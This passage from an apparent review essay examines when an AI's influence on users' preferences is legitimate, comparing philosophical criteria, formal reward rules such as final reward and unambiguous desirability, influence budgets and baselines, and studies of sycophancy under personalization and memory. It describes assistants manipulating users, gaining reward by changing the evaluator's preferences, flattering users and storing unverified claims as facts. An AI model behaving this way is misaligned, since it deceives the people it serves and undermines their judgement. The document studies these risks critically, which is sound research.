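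Susser and his co-authors also require the influence to be intentional, which matters for AI because nobody intended to change Alice. Training strengthened soothing replies because they raised a score, whether or not they gave her a good reason to worry less. That is easier to describe as carelessness than as a covert plan. But a standard of carelessness could also condemn much harmless entertainment, which tries to hold people's attention by whatever works. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note a similar problem with another definition, which could count a story as harmful because it plays on its readers' emotions.

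People who test AI models also have to decide whether to count failed attempts at manipulation. Susser and his co-authors say that manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware of it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes a harmful process, in which the model tries to get around someone's reasoning whether or not she changes her mind, from a harmful outcome, in which she changes to her own detriment. Counting attempts is practical for developers because they can observe them before releasing a model.

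### Whose interests the influence serves

Franklin and colleagues mention Richard Thaler's slogan "nudge, not sludge", where sludge means techniques that serve the people who use them rather than the people they influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that some definitions of manipulation likewise require the manipulator to benefit.

A change in someone's preferences can be legitimate even if the influencer benefits from it. Maya's tutor, for example, is paid. A better test is whose interests come first when the two conflict. A good tutor would tell Maya's parents when she no longer needed lessons. If Tom's companion app put his interests first, it would encourage him to see his friends, even though he would then use it less.

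An influence also isn't legitimate just because it serves the person's interests. The friends who post articles about alcohol care about the martini lover's health, but she might still resent being managed. The criterion also depends on what counts as Tom's interest. If it is whatever he now wants, his evenings with the companion serve him well, because using the app has led him to want them.

### Where the criteria disagree

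Applied to the four cases, the criteria give roughly these verdicts:

| Criterion | Maya's tutor | Tom's companion | Alice's assistant | Finley's feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves afterwards | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| She would accept the history | Acceptable | Unclear | Unacceptable | Unclear |
| She steered the change | Unclear | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unclear |
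| She gave permission | Unclear | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unclear |
| Nobody manipulated her covertly | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unclear | Unclear |
| The influence was not careless | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| It served her interests | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unclear |

Alice's case is the easiest to judge. She had said in advance what she wanted, and the assistant moved her away from it without her noticing. Her later approval raises one doubt, and the only other is whether influence that nobody intended can be covert manipulation.

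The doubts about Maya's tutor seem to reveal a problem with the criteria rather than with the tutor. A child can't give informed permission to develop an enthusiasm she has never felt, and she would learn very little if her teachers had to wait for that permission. Self-determination and permission therefore work better as criteria for adults, who can say how they want to change.

Finley's case has the most unclear verdicts and may be the most common kind. People often ask an assistant for help before they know what they want, so there is no earlier preference for it to violate. The feed clearly fails only the carelessness criterion, because it would have promoted conspiracy theories just as readily if they had kept Finley watching. That is a good reason to object to how the company designed the feed, but little reason for Finley to give up jazz.

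### When the influence produces the approval

We can't use a person's later approval to tell legitimate changes in their preferences from illegitimate ones, because the influence that changed the preferences also helped produce the approval. Pettigrew describes an extreme example, based on work by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein. A man is firmly against adopting a child. His government wants more people to adopt, so it uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on him until he agrees. He comes to love the child more than anything else in his life. When he learns what the government did, he is glad, because he would never have become a parent otherwise. The campaign passes the test of making people better off "as judged by themselves", but few people would call it legitimate.

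Paul's work on transformative experiences shows why we can't always ignore approval that comes after a change. Such experiences, which include becoming a parent or learning that one has a terminal illness, alter a person's core values. Someone who freely decides to adopt may also prefer her present life before the adoption and parenthood after it. If we count only her earlier preferences, we have to treat her love for her child as a mistake, but counting only the later ones would require us to accept the government's campaign.

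Appealing to meta-preferences doesn't solve the problem, because they can change too. Ashton and Franklin say they are more stable than ordinary preferences, since passing a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. That seems right for everyday choices like lunch, but Pettigrew observes that the two levels often change together. Before adopting a child, a person may want to remain someone who puts her friends first, and afterwards she may be glad to have become someone who puts her child first. Ashton and Franklin also warn that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her preferences with her full approval.

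Adding further levels of attitudes doesn't help either. Suppose we trust Tom's fondness for his AI companion because he is glad to be fond of it. We can then ask whether that gladness is really his own, and we would need a third attitude to support it, then a fourth to support the third. Wherever we stop, we rely on an attitude that no further attitude supports.

Frankfurt saw that the series of higher-order desires could go on without limit, and argued that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to a desire. The commitment then "resounds" through all the higher levels, and no further question arises for her. This plausibly explains how people stop doubting themselves, but it doesn't protect them against influence, because the most thoroughly indoctrinated person may also be the most decisive.

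### Four replies

One reply is to rely on consent the person gave before the influence began. That would rule out both the adoption campaign and what Alice's assistant did, while still allowing people to restrain themselves in advance. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man at work would most like to spend five minutes on social media. He would rather not log on at all than spend half an hour there, but he knows that once he logs on he will want the half hour. So he installs an app that logs him off after five minutes.

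Even this modest case is difficult, because the app takes away an option that he will want at the time. We can think of him as one person carrying out his own plan over the whole afternoon, or as a series of selves with different preferences, in which case an earlier self has restricted a later one. The second description seems strained for half an hour on social media, because he will return to his earlier view as soon as he logs off. It is more natural if Alice wrote her instruction two years ago and has since changed her goals. Prior consent is also hard to give for transformative experiences such as parenthood, since nobody who hasn't been a parent knows quite what they are agreeing to.

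Another reply, which is part of Ammann's account, is that a change is acceptable as long as the person can reverse it. This suits feeds and companions well, because they act gradually and people can stop using them. If Tom could easily turn off the sad messages, and still preferred the companion after a month without them, we would have better evidence that the preference was his. But being able to reverse a change is of little use to someone who no longer wants to, and some good changes, such as becoming a parent, can't be reversed. Ammann accepts that her standard would forgo some good outcomes, such as a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process let people back out. She thinks giving up on legitimacy risks something much worse.

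A third reply is to let outsiders judge. Alice's doctor, whom the assistant has not soothed, can see that she is eating badly. Outsiders are most useful for checking facts, such as whether the assistant misled her about her health. They have less authority over how much health she ought to trade for pleasure. Christman objects to making such outside standards part of autonomy, because they separate it from the judgements of the person who is supposed to be governing herself. He adds that, for any process we might ban, we can imagine someone who freely wants to form her preferences that way. For example, a smoker might ask a hypnotist to make her quit.

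The last reply looks for agreement between earlier and later selves. Pettigrew's own proposal is to average them. Suppose a woman rates her present life 8 out of 10 and life as a parent 4, but would rate parenthood 10 once she had adopted, and would go on rating her present life 8 if she didn't adopt. If her present self has weight $w$, the value of adopting is

$$4w + 10(1-w)$$

This is more than 8 when $w$ is less than a third. Pettigrew leaves open what the weights should be. His formula has the same form as the one Bernheim and colleagues use for choosing a worldview, and the same weakness. If a government could make her love parenthood enough that she rated it 20, adopting would score higher for any $w$ below three-quarters. Averaging therefore favours influence that produces stronger feelings, much as the total reward in Bob's case favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

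Requiring the earlier and later selves to agree avoids that problem, but if they must agree on the outcome, the rule blocks most transformative experiences. Asking them to agree on the method is more promising. A woman who doesn't want children can accept that long talks with friends who are parents might change her mind, while refusing to let anyone use subliminal messages. If she later adopts a child and is glad, knowing how her mind was changed, both selves have accepted the method. The government's campaign fails this test however much she loves her child. Alice's assistant also fails, because the earlier Alice would never have agreed to let it soothe her into giving up her goal.

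This combination of permission and later approval is probably the best available standard for adults, and under it a developer can't defend an assistant merely by showing that its users are satisfied. Its weakness is that the earlier self, who gives or refuses permission, may already have been shaped by illegitimate influence. Once Elsa belongs to the cult, she may refuse any conversation that could weaken her faith, and an assistant that respected her refusal would help the cult keep her. A friend who wanted to get her out would need a justification that didn't depend on her present wishes, such as that the cult had drugged her.

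## Can a rule for acceptable influence be written down?

The standard that a person's earlier and later selves should both accept how she changed may be a good one for adults, but developers can't train an assistant on it until someone turns it into a rule that a computer can apply. Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidate rules on small invented cases. In one, a system can turn Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories, into someone who loves them. Scoring each step by Bob's outlook at the time rewards the system for converting him, while scoring every step by his first outlook can lock him into that outlook. The other six rules avoid some of these failures but have their own.

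Bob's case is hard because the versions of him that the system could bring about don't all agree on which policy is best. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity. While Bob is a sceptic, he never wants to be shown the content, even if he later becomes a believer, but once he believes, he always wants to be shown it, even if he later stops believing.

### Six more rules

In the table, $r_\theta(t)$ is the score that a person with outlook $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$, and $H$ is the last step. Under the inaction policy, $\pi_0$, the assistant always does nothing.

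| Rule | Whose judgement counts | What the assistant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | The person at the end | Maximize $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$ |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the assistant | Maximize $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_0)\, r_\theta(t)$ |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step | Maximize $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ without changing how her outlook develops |
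| Myopic reward | The person now | Maximize $r_{\theta_t}(t)$ for the next step only |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person, $\theta^*$ | Maximize $\sum_t r_{\theta^*}(t)$ |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the assistant could bring about | Do at least as well as inaction by each version's total |

Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, but it gives an assistant an incentive to influence the person who will be judging. The system can get a higher reward by converting Bob in a single step. If it shows him conspiracy content, he becomes a believer and rates that choice +100, compared with +10 if it leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate an answer after reading all of it. If flattery in the answer wins them over, they rate it higher.

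Natural shifts reward accounts for how people change without an assistant's influence. Suppose Bob starts as a believer but would return to his sceptical outlook if left alone. The rule uses the believer's judgement only for the first step. Over four steps, the best policy shows him one piece of conspiracy content (+100) and then leaves him alone (+30). Scoring every step by his initial outlook would have kept him a believer throughout. However, the rule does not reward an assistant for helping someone develop better preferences than she would have reached by herself.

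Constrained real-time reward forbids any policy that changes how a person's outlook develops. This protects Bob, but it would also forbid Maya's tutor from teaching her to love mathematics. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this rule.

Myopic reward shortens the planning horizon to one step. This doesn't stop misleading headlines, because they are rewarded immediately. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would watch in that session. The system planned only one step ahead, but it based its predictions on sessions that earlier versions had shaped. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, it should eventually behave like one that plans over the whole session. This assumes accurate predictions, which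 they say are probably hard to get in practice.

Privileged reward relies on a single version of the person that the designer considers authoritative. One candidate, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the person as they would be if they knew more and thought faster. The rule works if the designer chooses well, but that choice is the problem the rule was supposed to solve. And if Infante and colleagues are right about SuperReasoner, even a perfectly informed person may have no ranking of options for the assistant to follow.

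### The reluctant poet

An assistant that serves only the preferences someone had at the start can still change them. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. The assistant persuades him to write, and writing puts him off poetry. The assistant gains nothing from this change, which is a side effect of getting him what he had wanted.

Natural shifts reward fails here too, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so the rule keeps using the ambitious man's scores. Under final reward, the assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops, so that he goes back to being an ambitious man who isn't a poet and looks back on his poetry with approval. Under real-time reward, the assistant leaves Derek alone because his misery counts as he feels it, but it converts Bob, so none of these rules gets both cases right.

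### Giving every version a veto

Real-time reward can also favour influence that every version of a person opposes. Suppose a man rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, but once influenced he rates them 25 and 20. Both versions would rather the assistant left him alone. Over four steps, leaving him alone earns a total reward of 20, while influencing him every time earns 60 (0 + 20 + 20 + 20), because he rates both options higher once influenced.

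Unambiguous desirability, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, rules this out. A policy $\pi$ is acceptable only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_0) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total score as judged by version $\theta$, and $\Theta$ contains every version that some policy could bring about. The rule never compares one version's scores with another's, so nobody has to decide whether the believer's +100 outweighs the sceptic's −100. Carroll and colleagues describe it as a generalization of Pettigrew's proposal that a nudge should be one that people judge beneficial both before and after it.

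To apply the rule to Bob, we let each version of him score all four steps:

| Pieces of conspiracy content shown | Sceptical Bob's total | Believing Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (inaction) | +40 | −400 |
| 1 | −70 | −200 |
| 2 | −180 | 0 |
| 3 | −290 | +200 |
| 4 | −400 | +400 |

Showing even one piece makes sceptical Bob worse off than inaction would, so he vetoes it, which leaves only inaction. Believing Bob hates inaction more than anything else on the list, but he can't veto it, because the rule compares every policy with inaction and inaction can't be worse than itself. So whichever version prefers to be left alone gets its way, however slight its preference and however strongly the others disagree.

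That is the right result for Bob, but the same reasoning would block a lot of good influence. Maya's tutor could put her off mathematics for life if he taught badly enough. A Maya who hated mathematics would therefore be one of the versions he could bring about, and she might veto the lessons even if he didn't intend to teach badly. A more capable assistant could bring about more versions of its user, and each would have a veto.

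The rule does sometimes permit action. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could talk Taylor into either. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so both careers pass. Carroll and colleagues add a second condition, Pareto efficiency, which rejects a policy if another acceptable one is better for some version and worse for none. This eliminates inaction but doesn't help the assistant choose between the careers, so Taylor's future may depend on the assistant's arbitrary choice.

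Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always satisfies the combined rule, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Taylor's case shows that inaction can fail the second condition, although it always passes the first. But Kanwal and Tran are right about most cases where people's earlier and later selves disagree, and those are the cases for which we need a rule.

### A budget for influence

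Kanwal and Tran consider influence natural and unavoidable, so they propose to limit it rather than forbid it. Their proposal, called bounded influence, compares how a person's preferences develop under the assistant's policy $\pi$ with how they would develop under a baseline policy, which they also write $\pi_0$ but which need not be inaction. The gap at time $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

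where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the ways things might go. The assistant has to respect two limits:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{for all } t$$

The budget $B$ is meant to limit the total amount of influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ is meant to limit its speed. Unlike a ban on influence, these limits would let a tutor or a therapist change people somewhat.

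The formulas don't quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. Suppose a vegetarian's liking for fish would stay at 2 out of 10 for ten weeks without the assistant, and that the budget $B$ is 8 and $\delta_{\max}$ is 3. One assistant pushes her liking up to 5 in the first week, and it falls back to 2 a week later. The gaps from the baseline add up to 3, so this assistant passes both limits. Another assistant raises her liking to 3, where it stays. The gap is never more than 1 but adds up to 10 over the ten weeks, so this assistant fails. The budget counts a lasting change again every week, so any permanent change eventually exceeds it. And $\delta_{\max}$ limits how far her liking is from the baseline at any time, not how fast it got there.

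Averaging creates another loophole. If an assistant is equally likely to push an undecided voter towards either of two opposing parties, her average position doesn't change, so the measured gap is zero. The constrained rule avoids this because it compares the full range of outcomes.

Better formulas could probably fix these problems, though they can't supply the baseline. A developer could, for example, limit how much the gap grows each week and compare ranges instead of averages. Kanwal and Tran call their model a sketch, and they combine bounded influence with other limits. One requires the person to endorse the outcome at the end. This requirement resembles final reward and would be easy to exploit by itself, but the influence budget restricts how far an assistant can go to produce the endorsement.

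### Compared with what?

Finley, who became obsessed with jazz after a video feed drifted towards it, is a good test. Suppose Finley's interest in jazz is now 8 out of 10 and we allow a feed to shift a taste by at most 5 points. With these invented numbers, the verdict depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Finley's interest under it | Shift caused by the feed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's taste at the start | 1 | +7 | Too much |
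| No feed, but a friend who plays in a jazz band | 5 | +3 | Acceptable |
| A feed of random clips | 2 | +6 | Too much |
| A "neutral" feed that gives every genre equal time | 4 | +4 | Acceptable |
| Last year's version of the feed | 9 | −1 | Acceptable |

Researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to stop robots from causing damage while doing a task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews methods that reduce a system's reward the further it moves the world from a baseline. Each common baseline has a known fault, and the same faults arise when the baselines are used to judge influence on people.

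The simplest baseline is the way things were when the system was switched on. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the same field, sets it aside because it leads to interference, where the system has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. When those changes are to a person's preferences, interference amounts to lock-in. If Finley had discovered jazz through the friend, a feed that followed this baseline would try to reverse Finley's new taste.

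A baseline in which the system never acted accounts for changes the system didn't cause, but it can give the system an incentive to undo its own good work. In an example Lindner and colleagues discuss, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Since the vase would have broken without the robot, an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The robot can therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A tutoring system with an influence budget could likewise get Maya through her exam and then put her off mathematics again.

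*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a baseline that is reset at each step to what would have happened if the system had done nothing instead of its last action. This removes the incentive to put the vase back, but it also removes good reasons to undo harm. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. The robot is penalized when it opens the door because the wind may knock over a vase, and closing the door behind it doesn't reduce that penalty. Similarly, once a companion app had made Tom dependent on it, his dependence would be part of the new baseline.

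Doing nothing isn't always safe either. A system driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. An assistant that does nothing for Alice leaves her exposed to fast-food advertising, which also shapes preferences. It may also be unclear what counts as inaction. A news feed has to show something, so Carroll and colleagues treat honest news as inaction in their clickbait example, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

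For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues had earlier suggested using random recommendations to approximate how preferences would develop naturally, though they questioned what "naturally" means. Random recommendations are easy to produce, but people don't normally encounter content at random. They treat such baselines only as ways for preferences to develop that they trust not to be too harmful, and they accept that this approach will penalize some harmless recommenders.

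Last year's system is the most practical baseline for a company, because the company already has the records. But if each version may move people a little further than the last, the limit won't prevent a long drift in one direction. A neutral baseline, which sounds fairer, depends on how someone defines neutral. It could mean giving every genre equal time or showing each in proportion to its popularity. Both definitions are reasonable, but if few people listened to jazz, Finley would hear much less of it under the second.

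Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the baseline is partly a value judgement. For education they suggest comparing an AI with a human tutor, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve harms such as addiction or discrimination. These suggestions are sensible, but they rely on a baseline that already represents acceptable influence. We would choose a good tutor for the comparison rather than a cult leader, so we need some idea of legitimate influence before we can measure departures from it. The distance measure has the same limitation, since it gives a new love of mathematics the same score as an equally large new love of gambling.

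### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues also give a more general reason to doubt that a formula could determine which influence is acceptable. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can encourage her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or leave her alone, which leaves her tired. While tired, she rates encouragement −100 and being left alone +10. Once energetic, she rates encouragement +100 and being left alone −100, even when rating what the trainer should do at times when she is tired.

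These are exactly Bob's numbers, and the two cases also share the same actions and pattern of changes. A rule that uses only this information must recommend the same policy for both people, so if the assistant should leave Bob alone but encourage Diana, every such rule is wrong about one of them. Under unambiguous desirability, the assistant leaves both alone, and Diana doesn't start exercising. Under real-time reward over three or more steps, it influences both, so Diana exercises but Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that encouraging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone. But anyone who thinks the cases differ must be relying on information that these rules don't use.

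One could object that the model should include whatever makes the cases different. For instance, Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she knew she would resist, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept that such facts matter, and they suggest extending the model so that people can score the change itself as well as what happens before and after it. But they doubt that developers could collect every relevant fact in practice, especially for a general assistant that deals with hobbies, politics and health in the same week.

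So even with a perfect record of what people wanted before and after, a formal test can't establish that influence is legitimate. It can still expose some bad policies, such as one that every version of the person opposes. To do more, it needs facts about how the change happened and what the person was told. Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits moves in this direction by forbidding an assistant to increase factual errors in the beliefs on which a person's preferences depend. This would separate Bob, whose new tastes rest on false theories, from Diana, who has only been told to go for a run. But someone has to judge which beliefs are false, and the limit wouldn't help with Finley, who can love jazz without being wrong about anything.

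## Does personalization harden what users already think and want?

Researchers have begun to test how a model's answers change when they give it information about the user. An assistant could harden a user's views in two steps. First, its answers lean towards what she already thinks. Then she becomes surer of it or stops considering anything else. Most of these studies test only the first step, so they do not show that users changed.

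### Two weeks of real conversations

Tests of sycophancy usually ask a model a single question with no information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini for everyday questions about topics such as coursework, budgeting and health. They sent an average of 90 messages each.

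The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had decided that the person asking was at fault in all ten. Each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and another model counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile, a summary of the student based on those conversations. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

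| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Without context, Gemini usually pointed out that the user was at fault. With a memory profile, it usually didn't.

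There is only weak evidence that models become more agreeable because a profile reveals what the student wants to hear. In the two models the researchers checked, a better understanding of the student's personality made no significant difference to how agreeable they were. Three models also became more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points, when they received unrelated conversations with nothing about the student. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may account for part of its effect. Jain and colleagues had to build their own profiles because companies don't give researchers access to their memory features through the usual programming interface, so commercial memory may behave differently.

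In a second test, two of the models explained a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation came to their own views. Giving a model the student's conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were about a quarter to half a point closer to her views than when it could infer nothing. So a model needs information about a user's politics to lean towards them, though it can flatter her without any information about her. Better memory might therefore reduce an assistant's mistakes about a user while making such leaning more common.

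Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* quotes Jain's warning that people who outsource their thinking to a model may end up in an echo chamber they can't escape. The worry is reasonable, but the study didn't track whether the students' political views changed.

### Reversing a stored preference

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models using user profiles they had invented or drawn from Reddit posts, with details such as age, health and preferences. The models answered using the profile, passages retrieved from invented past conversations, both, or neither.

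One measure rates answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for less drift towards the user's preferences. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 76 with no information about the user, 73 with retrieved passages and 10 with a user profile. All 13 models scored lower with a profile than without one. Another model scored the answers, and human annotators accepted about 85% of its verdicts on sycophancy in a sample.

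To check that the preference itself was causing the lean, the researchers reversed it, so that a user who had favoured A now favoured B. Of the sycophantic responses they tested, 94.8% switched to the opposite side. Suppose a user's profile says that she prefers renting to buying, and she asks which usually costs less over ten years. If the assistant answers "renting", but would answer "buying" if her profile stated the opposite preference, then her profile decided the answer rather than the evidence about housing costs.

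The 94.8% is a share of responses that already leaned the user's way, so it doesn't mean nearly all personalized answers are sycophantic. But it does suggest that a wrong guess stored in memory about a user's views on housing or politics could tilt later answers just as a real preference would.

An assistant can also keep a user's preferences from changing by leaving options out, as with George, whose assistant suggested only hobbies that fitted his existing values. Wang and colleagues pooled the models' suggestions for each of 100 requests for advice and identified which ones would be useful to each of 50 invented users. The models included between 71% and 87% of the useful suggestions without a user profile, but only between 34% and 53% with one. What they left out varied with the user's gender, age and health, often in stereotyped ways. People want an assistant to do some of the choosing,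 so a shorter list isn't always worse. But these percentages count only suggestions that suited the user, and she can't tell which ones are missing.

The researchers also asked each model to consider whether it needed the personal information before answering. This largely stopped the models from bringing up irrelevant facts about the user, but did less to stop them from slanting their answers toward the user. When GPT-5.4-mini had both a profile and retrieved passages, the instruction raised its resistance score from 20 to 48, still far below the score of over 99 it got with no information about the user.

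### Fitting the person and mirroring her judgement

An answer can change with the user's preferences without being sycophantic. If we edited a vegetarian's profile to say that she eats meat, the assistant should change its dinner suggestions but not its answer about whether vegetarians live longer. Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* that when a question has a verifiable answer, an assistant should personalize only the style.

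Appropriate fit covers tone, level of detail and constraints the user is known to have, such as an allergy or a budget. Mirroring adjusts the assistant's judgement to match hers. These invented examples show the difference for a vegetarian user:

| She asks | Fit | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| Do vegetarians live longer? | It explains the studies at her level | It makes the evidence sound stronger than it is |
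| Was I wrong to lecture my sister about her steak? | It answers gently | It tells her she did nothing wrong |
| Should I give up dairy too? | It takes her concern for animals into account | It gives only the reasons in favour |

The dairy question is the hardest because the right answer for her depends partly on her values. Tolety and colleagues ask whether agreeing with a harmless opinion is sycophantic when the question has no true answer. Even so, an assistant can use her values to decide which considerations matter most to her and still mention those against giving up dairy.

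In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested whether models keep warmth separate from agreement. They gave nine models short descriptions of invented people, without saying how to use the descriptions. A judge model then compared each personalized answer with a generic one. If personalization made no difference, each kind of answer would win about half the time.

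When the models gave personal advice, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons, but it more readily accepted the user's framing of her problem in only 27%. The models often used what they knew about her personality to suggest a different view of the problem. This made the advice more independent, though not necessarily better, since a diagnosis based on a personality sketch could be wrong or patronizing. In debates, personalization made the models less independent, and the personalized answer was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons. In the one model that Kelley and Riedl examined more closely, adding only the user's demographic details was enough to produce this effect, but adding neutral text of no personal relevance was not.

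They also used conflicts from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, and found that personalization made answers warmer without changing how much blame they assigned. The two results seem to conflict, possibly because Jain and colleagues' memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize. The studies also tested different models and measured blame differently. If the instruction is responsible, a developer could reduce the sycophancy by changing the instruction while keeping the user's profile.

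Another of Kelley and Riedl's tests resembles Alice's request for fast food. They created 250 scenarios in which someone's long-term goal conflicts with what she wants now. Over ten rounds, one copy of a model defended the goal while another argued for the immediate preference. The defender gave way more often as the rounds went on. Knowing who it was arguing with made no significant difference, but the defender gave way more often when the challenger drew on invented personal experiences. So if Alice describes her miserable week, an assistant may be more likely to abandon her health goal than if she just keeps asking for a burger. However, the test used only one model and no real users.

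Warmth may also be harmful. Kelley and Riedl point out that users may take an empathetic, hesitant answer as agreement, even if a careful reader would see that the assistant disagreed.

### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees?

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

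People rated the assistant as more trustworthy, competent, warm and satisfying when it shared their opinion. The effect was modest, with a one standard deviation increase in agreement associated with about a fifth of a standard deviation more trust. Matching the user's personality didn't have the same benefit, since introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did.

People also found the agreeing assistant more persuasive, yet they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Some of this difference may be a statistical artefact, because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whichever assistant they talked to. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so it couldn't measure this effect separately. Still, people gave the highest ratings to the assistants that challenged them least,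 so training on such ratings would reward agreement.

An assistant that starts out disagreeing with a user may move towards the user's view. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans for an experiment in which GPT-4o argued against their opinions on controversial topics for at least ten minutes. By the end, the model's stance had moved an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, generally towards the user's side. When the model had information about the user's background and opinions, its stance moved 1.5 points. Users didn't rate the personalized version as more sycophantic than the standard one.

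The users' own opinions moved by about 0.9 points in both groups, compared with 0.75 among people who had only read an opposing statement, a difference that could have been due to chance. These averages measure how far opinions moved but not in which direction, so some people may have become more convinced while others became less so. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that personalization hardened anyone's views, but it does show that people can face much less opposition than intended without having changed their minds.

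### How memory preserves a mistake

When an assistant has memory, its agreement with a user can affect later conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes "persistent sycophancy", in which an assistant accepts a user's claim, writes it into its notes and relies on the note in a later conversation, when it can no longer see the original exchange. For example, if a user says that a supplement cured her migraines and the assistant stores this as a fact, it may later recommend the supplement to her as though it had independent evidence.

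Other tests also suggest that memory encourages deference. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that turning memory on made models use more agreeable and deferential language with users of varied backgrounds. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems that developers can add to assistants and concluded that such systems may increase sycophancy. But an assistant sometimes needs to remember facts about a user, such as that they are vegetarian, to be helpful. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a model can use a memory, limit its influence, ignore it or update it as the situation requires.

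### Preferences that the user has outgrown

It is difficult for an assistant to keep up with a user's preferences when she doesn't say they have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) tests whether models can work out a user's new preferences from events in her life. In one example, a restaurant owner who has just been through a break-up likes her assistant to comfort her with stories. Over the next two months, her restaurant burns down, her community helps rebuild it and she wins an award. By December, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost, and the model has to choose from five replies. One tells her a story, which she would have wanted in September, and another gives her a three-step plan.

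People rarely record when their preferences change, so real conversations don't provide correct answers to test against. Li and colleagues instead used software to set each simulated user's preferences and the timing of any event that changed them, and then to generate six months of matching conversations. The conversation about the event never states the new preference, though later ones may reveal it. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, including some whose preferences stayed the same.

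The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without the conversation history, which removed questions where the most natural-looking reply was the right one.

Li and colleagues conclude that models keep relying on outdated preferences, but their main results support this only weakly. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly. Most of the excess comes from questions written by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2%. It was about 25% for questions written by the other two models. Accuracy was also only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, and the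 models were poor at identifying both.

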